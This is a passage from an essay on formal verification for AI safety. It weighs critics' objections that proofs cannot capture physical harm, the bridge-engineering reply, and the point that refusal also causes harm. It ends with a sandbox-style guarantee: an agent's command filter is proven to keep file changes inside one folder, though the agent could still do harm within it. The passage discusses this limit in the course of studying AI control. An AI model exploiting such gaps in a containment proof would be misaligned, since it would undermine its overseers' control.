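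Critics of formal guarantees mostly object to the link between the proof and the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about are physical. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody would require a model of the human body accurate enough to derive the molecule's effects, along with detailed facts about the people who might take it. Better AI provers don't supply either. Supporters can reply that a cautious model may be enough. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold without knowing the position of every atom, by assuming that the steel is weaker than it probably is. This works well for steel because engineers know which direction of error is safe. The safe direction is much less clear for a system that advises millions of people, because refusing to answer can also do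 harm.

Every step already works for binary addition, where the program is short, the specification is a line of arithmetic, and everyone agrees on what a sum is. No step yet works for a language model and a concept like harm. Researchers can, however, choose specifications that avoid the difficult concept. For example, proving that an AI agent's commands never change files outside one folder doesn't require a theory of harm or an understanding of the agent's network, because the proof only has to cover the ordinary program that filters the commands. Current tools could probably produce such a proof, but the agent could still write something harmful inside the folder.
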